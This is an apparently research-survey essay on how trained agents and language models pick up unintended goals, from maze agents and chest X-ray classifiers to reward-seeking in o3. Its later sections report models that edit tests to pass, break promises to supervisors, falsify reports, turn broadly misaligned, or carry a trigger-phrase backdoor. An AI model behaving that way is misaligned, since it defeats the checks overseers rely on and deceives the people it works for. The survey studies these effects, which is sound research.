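In a game about chopping trees, new trees appeared faster when more trees were left standing. While the agent was clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward, so "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" both fitted its experience. Its growing skill then created a new situation, in which it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. When the experimenters set the minimum rate of new growth to zero, the agent wiped out the trees permanently.

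### Training on one object and then another

These experiments each tested one or two ambiguities. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied many training histories in the same kind of maze. In a *single-stage pipeline*, an agent learns to reach one object, such as a red cross. In a *two-stage pipeline*, the agent then learns to reach a second object.

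Each maze was an eight-by-eight grid with randomly placed walls. The 12 possible goal objects were crosses, diamonds, plus signs and rings, each in black, red or blue. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step. Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then trained a separate copy of each agent on each of the eight red or black objects for another 3 million steps. They left out blue goals in this second stage because the network's input treats red and blue symmetrically. The main analysis therefore covered 108 agents, 12 trained in one stage and 96 in two.

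The test placed two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. A new colour and two new shapes brought the total to 24 objects, which form 276 pairs. Each agent had 100 attempts at each pair. An agent's "preference" for an object means only that the agent reaches that object first more often.

These preferences were mostly consistent, although training never required them to be. Brown and Young gave each object a score, like a chess rating, so that the gap between two scores determined the probability of choosing one object over the other. If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, the scores predict that it will choose A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure is an average over the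 larger set of agents that Brown and Young used for modelling.

Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. Koch and colleagues found the opposite preference, for colour over shape, with yellow gems. Both groups used convolutional networks, which are designed for images, and the same training algorithm. The result seems to depend on the particular shapes and colours, and perhaps on the details of the network.

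Goals learned early persisted through later training. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage. An observer who looked only at the latest rewards would therefore have missed part of what the agent had learned.

If the two goals shared a feature, the first stage also hindered the learning of new features. An agent trained first on another red object and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross. It could already earn rewards by heading for red, so it had less to learn about crosses. The training curves support this explanation. Performance often dropped when the goal changed, but in some pipelines it did not, because the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued. Gradient starvation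 in classifiers is a similar effect. Psychologists call a version of it in animals *blocking*, in which an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light.

### Deriving the latent policy gradient

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. Their method, the *latent policy gradient*, replaces the 4.8 million adjustable numbers in the agent's network with ten, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change those ten.

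Let w be the list of these ten numbers. An object is a list φ with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each feature it lacks. Its value to the agent is

v = φ · Sw

where S is the *saliency matrix*, which sets how strongly the features count and how training on one affects another. If the maze contains only the goal, the agent reaches it with probability

p = eᵛ ÷ (1 + eᵛ)

The simulated training increases the quantity

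J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The term h(p) is largest when p is one half. Its weight τ keeps the simulated agent imperfect, as real agents always are.

Gradient ascent changes w in the direction that increases J fastest. By the chain rule, that direction is a product of three parts:

- dJ/dp = 1 + τ log[(1 − p)/p] = 1 − τv, because (1 − p)/p = e⁻ᵛ
- dp/dv = p(1 − p)
- dv/dw = Sᵀφ, where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped

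Multiplying them gives

∇J = (1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ

Since p(1 − p) is always positive, the changes stop only when v = 1/τ. Until then, every change to w is a multiple of Sᵀφ. If training starts from w₀ and continues until the changes stop, the result is

w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) ÷ ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The expression in round brackets is how far the goal's value is below 1/τ at the start. ‖Sᵀφ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Sᵀφ.

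Suppose S is diagonal, with entries of 1 for colours and 2 for shapes. Training on one feature then has no direct effect on another. All ten numbers start at 0, and the agent trains on a red cross. Sᵀφ has a 1 for red and a 2 for cross, and the sum of their squares is 5. If V is 1/τ, training sets the number for red to V/5 and the number for cross to 2V/5.

Multiplying by S again gives the features' values, which are 1 × V/5 = 0.2V for red and 2 × 2V/5 = 0.8V for cross. A blue cross therefore has 0.8 of the red cross's value, and a red ring has 0.2. The ratio is 4 to 1, even though cross is only twice as salient as red, because saliency affects both how fast a feature's number grows and how much effect that number has on behaviour.

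### Two-stage training as successive projection

Now suppose the same agent trains on a red ring. The ring starts with a value of 0.2V because it is red, so training has to add only 0.8V. It again splits the increase 1 to 4, adding 0.16V to red and 0.64V to ring, and does not reduce the value of cross.

The table shows each feature's value as a fraction of V.

| Training history | Red | Blue | Cross | Ring |
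|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Red ring | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.36 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 0.36 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Red cross, then blue ring | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Blue ring, then red cross | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

After training on the red cross and then the red ring, the simulated agent values the ring at 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and the cross at 0.36 + 0.80 = 1.16. It would therefore choose the cross, its old goal, over the ring, its current one, more often than not. Training in the opposite order reverses this preference. If the goals share no feature, the order makes no difference.

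Brown and Young describe this geometrically. All the settings of w that give a goal the value 1/τ form a *hyperplane*, the equivalent of a flat surface in ten-dimensional space. Training moves w to the nearest point on that surface, which is called *projection*. The second stage then projects w onto the surface for the second goal. Earlier preferences persist because each stage makes the smallest sufficient change, altering only what affects its own goal's value. If the two surfaces are at right angles, as they are for the red cross and the blue ring, the second projection keeps w on the first surface, and w ends up in the same place whichever goal is trained first.

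### How well the model predicts

Brown and Young added 190 agents trained on further pipelines, which included extra objects that earned no reward, and fitted the model to all 298 agents. The model has 57 fitted parameters shared across all the agents: 55 in the saliency matrix, one for τ and one for the starting value of w. They measured error by comparing the predicted and observed frequencies with which agents reached either object or neither.

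| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for all outcomes | 0.3679 |
| Model using only the last stage | 0.2041 |
| Model using both stages but ignoring their order | 0.1534 |
| Full model | 0.1513 |
| Feature scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.1247 |

The last row shows the lowest possible error for any method that adds up feature values. The full model's error is about 89% of the way from the error of assigning equal chances to that limit. Using only the last stage of training is much less accurate, so the earlier stages matter.

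The order of training matters less. In the main set, only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents had goals that shared exactly one feature, and Brown and Young found strong order effects only for shared features. They acknowledge that their model may not fully capture these effects. Order made a larger difference in a harder test, in which they fitted the model only to single-stage agents and used it to predict two-stage ones. The error was 0.1851 when the model included the order of training and 0.2018 when it did not.

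The fitted matrix also explains why shape did not always outweigh color. In the model, a feature's influence on generalization corresponds to a diagonal entry of SSᵀ. The entry is about 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond, so red outweighs diamond but not cross. A version with a diagonal saliency matrix, like the one in the worked example, had a larger error of 0.1765, so training on one feature affects the value of others.

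All the agents used one type of network and one training algorithm, in small mazes with at most two stages. Brown and Young trained each agent from a single random start, so an unusual preference in one agent might be due to chance. They argue that the many similar pipelines partly make up for this. That is reasonable for averages but less so for individual agents. The model also assumes that feature values add up, so it could not represent a goal such as "red crosses, but not other red things or other crosses". Much longer training might weaken the effects of salience and early goals.

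### Goals or habits

It is debatable whether these agents have goals or only habits. A habit is a fixed response to what the agent sees, such as moving right whenever the way is clear. An agent with a goal would find another route when its usual one was blocked. Koch and colleagues hold that a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing one helps predict its behaviour. This rules out empty goals such as "do whatever it does". Shah and colleagues take a similar view but also require the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation.

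The later version of the paper by Koch and colleagues includes a formal test that compares two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent was heading for a particular square, with some random slips, or it was a *device*, which responds in a fixed way to whatever is immediately in front of it, also with random slips. According to the test, the probability that the agent was goal-seeking was above 99.9% for a path leading to the old goal position, and about 7% for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route.

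This shows that the test can separate the two kinds of failure, but not that the trained agents have goals. Koch and colleagues generated the paths with simple rules that imitated trained agents, rather than recording them from real ones. The devices were also very simple, and a more complex habit might have explained the paths just as well. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments grow.

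The agent's behavior at the permeable wall is the clearest evidence that it learned a habit of moving right. An agent trying to reach the end of the level would stop once it got there, but this one keeps going. The agents in the cheese mazes are harder to describe as following such a habit, because reaching the upper right corner of an unfamiliar maze can require moves to the left or down.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) found that a single agent went to the cheese in some mazes and to the cheese's old location in others. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the upper right corner, predicted where it went with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The paper concludes that the agent has more than one goal and that the maze influences which one it pursues. But a habit of turning towards nearby cheese could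 produce the same pattern.

The consistent preferences that Brown and Young measured do not settle whether an agent has a goal either, because an agent that simply steered more strongly towards crosses than towards red would also choose consistently. Blocked routes are a better test, because an agent with only a steering habit would get stuck where an agent with a goal would take a detour. Mazes are full of blocked routes, so reaching a distant corner of a maze is better evidence of a goal than running to the right in CoinRun.

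## Experiments on which goal language models learn

The maze agents could learn to seek crosses or red things, but nothing in their mazes showed how their rewards were calculated. Language models learn from text that includes descriptions of how companies train language models, so their candidate goals can include both "do what the designer wants" and "do what the grader rewards". These two goals earn the same reward whenever the grader scores an answer as the designer would. The parcel robot's reward had the same ambiguity, between the mat and the camera, but the robot had no information about cameras when training began.

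In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define a model as *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They use this definition because they can test it by changing the model's belief and seeing whether its behaviour changes. A model that earns high rewards out of habit, without representing a grader, is not reward-seeking. The definition includes models that want approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

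Experimenters need a case in which the grader rewards something other than what the designer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, gives an example in which a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the input describes a grader that rewards even ones. A late *checkpoint* of OpenAI's o3 (a copy saved during training) answered 4.

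Planted notes like this one are an unreliable test, because a model may disbelieve the note, or recognize the test and do what it thinks the testers want. In one transcript, a model sided with the users, as an obedient model would have, but did so on the grounds that graders would reward it.

### Planting beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues instead changed the models' beliefs through further training. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that treat a chosen claim as true, and fine-tuned the model under test on them. In one invented transcript of a company meeting, a speaker reports that OpenAI's leadership regards double quotation marks in code as a matter of core values. The documents describe only what somebody prefers and never show an AI system acting on the preference, because the model could then imitate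 that system.

Planting a single belief in a model was not enough to show which goal it had learned. Suppose a model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and starts to write more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started using comprehensions.

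The beliefs therefore have to be *contrastive*. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, while another copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users don't) − (rate when users prefer them and the grader doesn't)

If comprehensions appear in 80% of the first copy's programs and 30% of the second's, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that always did what users wanted would have a gap of −100. For averages over many tasks, Højmark and colleagues use log-odds, which count a rise from 50% to 60% about the same as a rise from 90% to 93%. In percentage points, a habit that was already almost universal could show only a small increase.

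The researchers tested three choices of coding style that make little difference to quality: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail. They set the grader's preferences against those of users, those of OpenAI's leadership, and the requirements of an invented European law. The law served as a control because a model has little reason to follow it while coding. The researchers used about 4,600 documents for each preference and matched the two sides in tone and amount of text.

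### Checking the method on models with known aims

Nobody knows in advance which authority an ordinary model follows, so the researchers trained three models to follow known ones. They fine-tuned copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to please the grader, the users or the leadership, using examples from office-like tasks in which the three wanted different things. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority for all three models. The model trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in favor of the grader over users.

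On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and that the model trained to please users had learned its role less firmly than the others. It had still moved towards users compared with the original. The method thus seems better at detecting changes in a model than at showing which authority it prefers. Differences between the documents could also bias a single measurement, but they would affect every checkpoint of the same model alike.

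### What changed during o3's training

The researchers then tested four checkpoints from a training run that used reinforcement learning to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every combination of style choice, pair of authorities and direction, and gave the copies 14 kinds of coding task.

The average gap in the grader's favour grew from early to late checkpoints, whichever authority the grader was paired with. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on the short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, but uncertain for some pairings in two of the other main tasks.

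Later checkpoints might have absorbed the documents better, or reasoned for longer and so recalled them more often. The steady gaps between users, leadership and European law are only partial evidence against these explanations. A model with no preference between users and leadership would show no gap between them however well it remembered the documents, so better recall combined with an unchanging preference for the grader could produce the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues examined these explanations separately and concluded that none of them accounted for the results.

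Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a leadership that demands honesty, and another set swapped these preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it could not finish its coding task without it.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
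|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. Someone who tested only the copy with that belief would have seen it keep its promise nine times in ten. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, perhaps because they discussed promises so much. The results were similar in a second task, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report.

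This is the most direct evidence so far that training can push a language model towards satisfying the grader rather than pursuing the intended goal, but it comes from a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the planted beliefs may not have taken hold. Højmark and colleagues had warned about the second possibility, because they needed many attempts to find documents and settings that worked, and even then models often failed to recall the beliefs in complex tasks.

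### Models that learned to cheat

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had separately trained two models on coding tasks that rewarded any program that passed a set of automatic tests. Both models learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared these models with the originals on the choice between comprehensions and loops, measuring the grader's average gap over its three rivals. The gap rose from 33 points to 86 for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had also judged to have learned cheating less strongly. The planted documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models had apparently learned something more general than how to edit them.

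The rewards in Redwood's training were wrong, not just ambiguous, so they were evidence against the goal "do what the designer wants". Given these rewards, a careful Bayesian reasoner would also have put more weight on the goal of satisfying the grader. The o3 result is harder to interpret because a commercial training run can contain both ambiguous and wrong rewards, which Friedl and colleagues treat in separate theorems.

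The goal "do what the grader rewards" can be divided further. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes models that seek a high reward for the whole task, models that seek reinforcement of each separate action during training, and models that seek deployment. All three might respond to information about what the grader prefers, so the contrastive test might not distinguish them.

### How a head start grows

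Language models usually practise on each task several times, and training compares the attempts with one another. An attempt's *advantage* is how far its reward lies above the group's average, measured in standard deviations. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour that appears in a fraction π of the attempts, with a mean advantage Ā, gains the following amount of log-weight in each batch:

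Δθ = κη · π · Ā

The product κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Suppose a behaviour earns g standard deviations more than the alternatives. Its advantage over the group's average is (1 − π)g, because the average includes the behaviour itself. Its growth is therefore proportional to π(1 − π)g, which is slow while the behaviour is rare, fastest when half the attempts show it, and slow again once nearly all do.

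When two goals earn the same reward, the formula favors the one the model already follows more often. Suppose a model does what the designer wants in 10% of its attempts, does what the grader rewards in 1%, and does something less well rewarded in the rest. The grader makes no mistakes, so the two goals earn the same. Bayes' rule would keep the ratio between them at 10 to 1. Under the formula, the more common goal gains log-weight ten times as fast because it appears in ten times as many attempts. If the remaining attempts count as a single alternative, the ratio will have reached about 250 to 1 by the time 99% of attempts follow one of the two goals.

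A grader's mistakes can counteract this head start. But at these frequencies, following the grader would need ten times the advantage of following the designer for training to strengthen both goals equally fast. Training can't strengthen a goal that guides none of the attempts, however much reward it would have earned. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues on similar grounds that researchers should pay attention to which motivations a model tries out during training, since training can evaluate only those.

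The starting frequencies come from earlier stages of training. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses a simple simulation to illustrate several effects of this starting point, including a "rich-get-richer" dynamic. Geodesic also studies what it calls the pre-RL alignment checkpoint, the alignment-related properties a model has acquired from text and worked examples before heavy reinforcement learning.

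The *Beam Model Technical Report* provides some evidence from real training by comparing predicted with actual gains across 318 training runs. A behaviour's frequency after training on worked examples helped to predict its later frequency, but reinforcement learning could change it dramatically. Predictions were more accurate when they combined the starting frequency with the behaviour's advantage under the reward. Researchers could observe and count the behaviours in these runs, but two goals that produce the same answers are much harder to count separately, which is why Højmark and colleagues had to plant beliefs.

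### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If reasoning about the grader starts out rare, it needs some other advantage to take over. *Physics of RL* proposes that the advantage is generality. In this toy model, an attempt either includes reasoning about how to get reward or relies on local habits that suit one training environment. The expected reward in that environment is

J = ps + (1 − p)l

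where p is the probability of reasoning about reward, s is the average reward with such reasoning (the "reward-seeking skill"), and l is the average reward without it (the "local skill"). Let z be the log-odds of p and y the log-odds of l. Training that increases J as fast as possible then changes them at these rates:

- dz/dt = a · p(1 − p)(s − l)
- dy/dt = b · (1 − p) · l(1 − l)

The constants a and b are *learnabilities*, which set how quickly training can change each quantity. A similar equation describes the reward-seeking skill.

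Reasoning about reward becomes more common only while it earns more reward than local habits do, that is, while s is greater than l. At first p is small, so local habits get most of the practice, and as they improve, the difference between s and l shrinks. In a single environment, reward-seeking prevails over local habits if it starts with a large enough lead in skill and local habits improve slowly. It can also prevail without an initial lead if the reward-seeking skill improves very fast.

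Training on more environments changes how fast reward-seeking develops relative to local habits, because a habit of asking what the grader will reward can carry over from one environment to another. In the extreme case, this habit carries over completely and local habits don't carry over at all. With N similar environments, z then changes N times as fast and y changes no faster. Suppose also that reasoning about reward always succeeds, that local habits succeed in 10% of attempts at first, and that a equals b. Dividing one equation by the other then gives the number of environments needed for half of all attempts to be reward-seeking by the time local habits succeed 99% of the time.

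| Share of attempts that are reward-seeking at the start | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 |
| 0.1% | 64 |
| 0.01% | 635 |

Making the reasoning ten times rarer raises the requirement about tenfold. *Physics of RL* reports a similar pattern, a nearly straight line on a log-log plot. The pattern also appeared in simulations with differing environments, provided that reward-seeking had an advantage in skill on average and carried over at least as well as local skills.

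The model's result depends largely on those conditions. The model also assumes that getting better at a task by habit does not improve the attempts that reason about reward, which its author considers unrealistic. One reader of the post objected that arithmetic also carries over between environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Another thought that motives tied to a particular context might make the best strategies there easier to notice and learn.

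A more serious gap for the question of ambiguous rewards is that reward-seeking competes only with local habits in this model. The model omits another general strategy, working out what the designer wants, which is also useful in every environment and gets just as much reward as long as the grader is right. Varied training could strengthen either general strategy at the expense of habits. Which one benefits more would depend on how common each is at the start, how easily each improves, and how often the grader is wrong.

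*Physics of RL* proposes tests but does not carry them out. Researchers could train small language models with a chosen skill gap and starting frequency, measure how far each skill carries over, and check whether adding environments lowers the starting frequency that reward-seeking needs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *trait selection decomposition*, which formally measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. This could help developers find what makes misaligned traits spread and address the cause. The team checked the framework against several reinforcement learning set-ups. The trend in o3 fits the toy model's prediction that variety favours reward-seeking, but it doesn't test that prediction because nobody compared o3 with a copy trained on fewer kinds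 of task.

### Narrow lessons that teach a broad trait

Ambiguity also arises when developers fine-tune a model on examples of one narrow behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (published in *Nature* in January 2026), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and didn't mention it. They then asked the model a selected set of open-ended questions on unrelated subjects, and about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, for example, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*.

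Both "write insecure code" and "harm the person asking" fit all 6,000 examples. A control experiment showed that the goal the model learned depended on the requests as well as the code. The researchers kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. After this training, the broad misalignment almost disappeared. "Harm the person asking" no longer explained the examples well, because the person now needed insecure code.

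The broad reading is not absurd as an inference about whoever wrote the original answers. A programmer who hid thousands of security holes in code for trusting customers would probably be untrustworthy in other matters too. From the designer's point of view, the mistake is that the model adopted this character as its own.

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated why a model would adopt the broad trait when the narrow one is enough. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, so it doesn't depend on code. In some models, up to 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The effect also appeared in a model with half a billion parameters, which is very small for a language model.

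*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) shows that a model can learn a narrow bad behaviour without becoming broadly misaligned. The researchers trained a model to give bad medical advice and penalised any change in its answers on other subjects. The resulting model gave bad medical advice but was otherwise normal. They then compared the internal changes that produce narrow misalignment with those that produce broad misalignment. The broad solution fitted the training examples better and was more robust to random disturbances. It also had more influence on the model's predictions of ordinary text, which suggests that earlier training had already made the underlying distinction important.

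This resembles the shortcut experiments on classifiers. The broad trait is highly available to the network, whereas "give bad advice, but only about medicine" requires it to learn a boundary that it doesn't need to fit the examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports related evidence. It identifies a pattern of activity inside misaligned versions of GPT-4o that is associated with morally questionable characters. Strengthening or weakening this pattern made the model's answers more or less misaligned, and fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, so a small amount of fine-tuning may be enough to select one of them.

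### Explaining the behaviour in the prompt

The control experiment with the security class suggests a remedy. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leaves it out when people use the model. Daniel Tan and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 by fine-tuning a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When they added an instruction to the training examples that the model always speaks Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English when the instruction was absent. They also used the method against emergent misalignment. Training the model with instructions to be malicious made it less malicious on ordinary prompts than training it without them.

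Without the instruction, the examples show Spanish answers that nobody asked for, which rules out "speak Spanish only when told to". With the instruction, that explanation fits as well as "always speak Spanish". But a model that already follows instructions has very little to learn before it speaks Spanish when told to. It gives the Spanish answers a high probability from the start, so training on the examples barely changes it. This is gradient starvation again, but here it helps keep the model from learning an unwanted habit.

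In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried the method on cheating in realistic coding environments. Models that learned to cheat on these tasks also became deceptive and uncooperative in others. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the broader misalignment fell by 75–90%. Højmark and colleagues attribute such results to a smaller conflict between what the developers appear to want and what the grader rewards, since a model with permission to cheat can earn the reward without learning to defy anyone.

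A model may learn the wrong rule from inoculated examples, since they fit "misbehave whenever the prompt looks like those in training" as well as "misbehave when told to". Jan Dubiński and colleagues reported in *Conditional Misalignment* (2026) that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind cues in the context instead of removing it. A model may then pass a test of ordinary questions but misbehave when a prompt happens to contain the cue. Betley and colleagues had already produced this problem deliberately by training a model to write insecure code only after a trigger phrase. The model was broadly misaligned when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise.

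Inoculation also requires the designer to know which behaviour to name. Replying in Spanish and editing tests are easy to describe in a prompt, but a grader's blind spots are mostly mistakes nobody has noticed yet.

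## Observations of unintended concepts in real systems

In most of the earlier experiments, researchers picked the proxy themselves and built a test to expose it. Developers of a real system don't know which proxy to look for, or whether there is one. The following cases come from systems built for ordinary purposes, or from research meant to assess them. In each case, someone first had to notice a problem.

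### The pneumonia classifier and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They trained one network on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, then tested it on images from a hospital network in Indiana. They measured accuracy by *AUC*, the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

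| Method | Test images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Network | NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Network | Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| Network | NIH only | 0.733 |
| Network | Indiana | 0.815 |
| Ranking by hospital, ignoring the image | NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.861 |

The network performed better on images from both hospitals combined than on images from either one alone, which would be strange if it used only the lungs. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. More than 90% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from NIH, so the hospital alone predicted the label well.

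A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two hospitals. Heatmaps showed that it relied heavily on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because the hospital could be identified from most individual regions of an image.

To check that the difference in disease rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in those rates. When 5% of the images from each hospital showed pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on new images from the same hospitals but only 0.641 in Indiana.

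Højmark and colleagues cite this as a classifier that learned to recognize the hospital rather than the disease, which is too strong. The network still scored 0.805 on images from Mount Sinai alone, where recognizing the hospital could not help, so it must have used something else too. Much of that was probably the disease, but some of it may have been another proxy. Pneumonia was more common on Mount Sinai's wards than in its emergency department, and a network could tell portable X-rays from the two apart every time. The wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with inverted colours, which Zech and colleagues noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. The Indiana result is also imprecise, because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

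### The pneumothorax classifier and the chest drain

The NIH images contained another proxy, the chest drain, which is a tube doctors commonly insert to treat a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Zech and colleagues warned that a classifier might learn to detect the drain. Testing at a different hospital might never have revealed this, because hospitals elsewhere use drains too. Such a classifier could do well on their images and still be of little use to a doctor looking for untreated patients.

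Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found that a network trained on the NIH chest X-rays to detect pneumothorax relied partly on the chest drains used to treat it. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and saw that many of the missed cases had no drain. Labelling the test images for drains showed that 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Cases without a drain are untreated and can be fatal, while treated cases are usually harmless.

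The gap might have other causes, since Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also expected cases with drains to have more accurate labels. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) tested the effect of drains more directly. Earlier research had found that pneumothorax classifiers performed differently on men and women, and the two groups had drains at different rates. The gap between the sexes was clear in the original data but no longer statistically significant once the researchers balanced the data for drains. They concluded that drains caused a large part of it.

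Software can help with the search. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax images by the network's internal activity. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in a group with many errors and 84% of those in a group with few. But the same method barely separated the subgroups that mattered in X-rays of bones and joints. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to discard details that don't help with its task, so methods that rely on its internal activity may miss the detail that explains the errors. Sorting the images by patient records doesn't help either if nobody recorded that detail.

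The drain is still a test case for proposed remedies. CheXpert, a widely used collection of chest X-rays, has no labels for drains, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had to train a second classifier to find them and discard the images that classifier was unsure about. Newer models that handle both images and text have related problems. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that good overall accuracy can conceal a collapse on particular diagnoses, although a collapse alone doesn't show which concept a model has learned.

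These cases show that unintended concepts arise in ordinary work, but counting them would not show how common the problem is, because undiscovered proxies are missing from the literature. Finding the hospital proxy took images from several hospitals, and finding the drain took a specialist willing to look through the errors.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

In both medical cases, the proxy carried information about the label, so the most accurate classifier for the training data would have used it. Similarly, doctors draw surgical ink around skin lesions that worry them, and a classifier can learn to look for the ink. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call such failures *structural* and expect identically trained networks to share them.

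They were more interested in *underspecification*, which is closer to an ambiguous reward. Training is underspecified if it could produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out data (examples from the same source that were not used in training).

Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a person is infectious. Early on, almost everybody is still susceptible, so infections grow at the rate

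β − 1/D

and case counts reveal only this difference. Suppose infections are growing at a rate of 0.2 per day. That fits β = 0.3 with D = 10, and it fits β = 0.7 with D = 2 just as well. With the first pair, about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and with the second, less than 5%. Which pair a fitting program returns can depend on the value of D it starts from.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image network on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the *random seed*, the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. They then ran *stress tests*, which change the images in ways that matter in practice.

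| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet images | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| The same images, heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| The same images, with altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ObjectNet, everyday objects in varied settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

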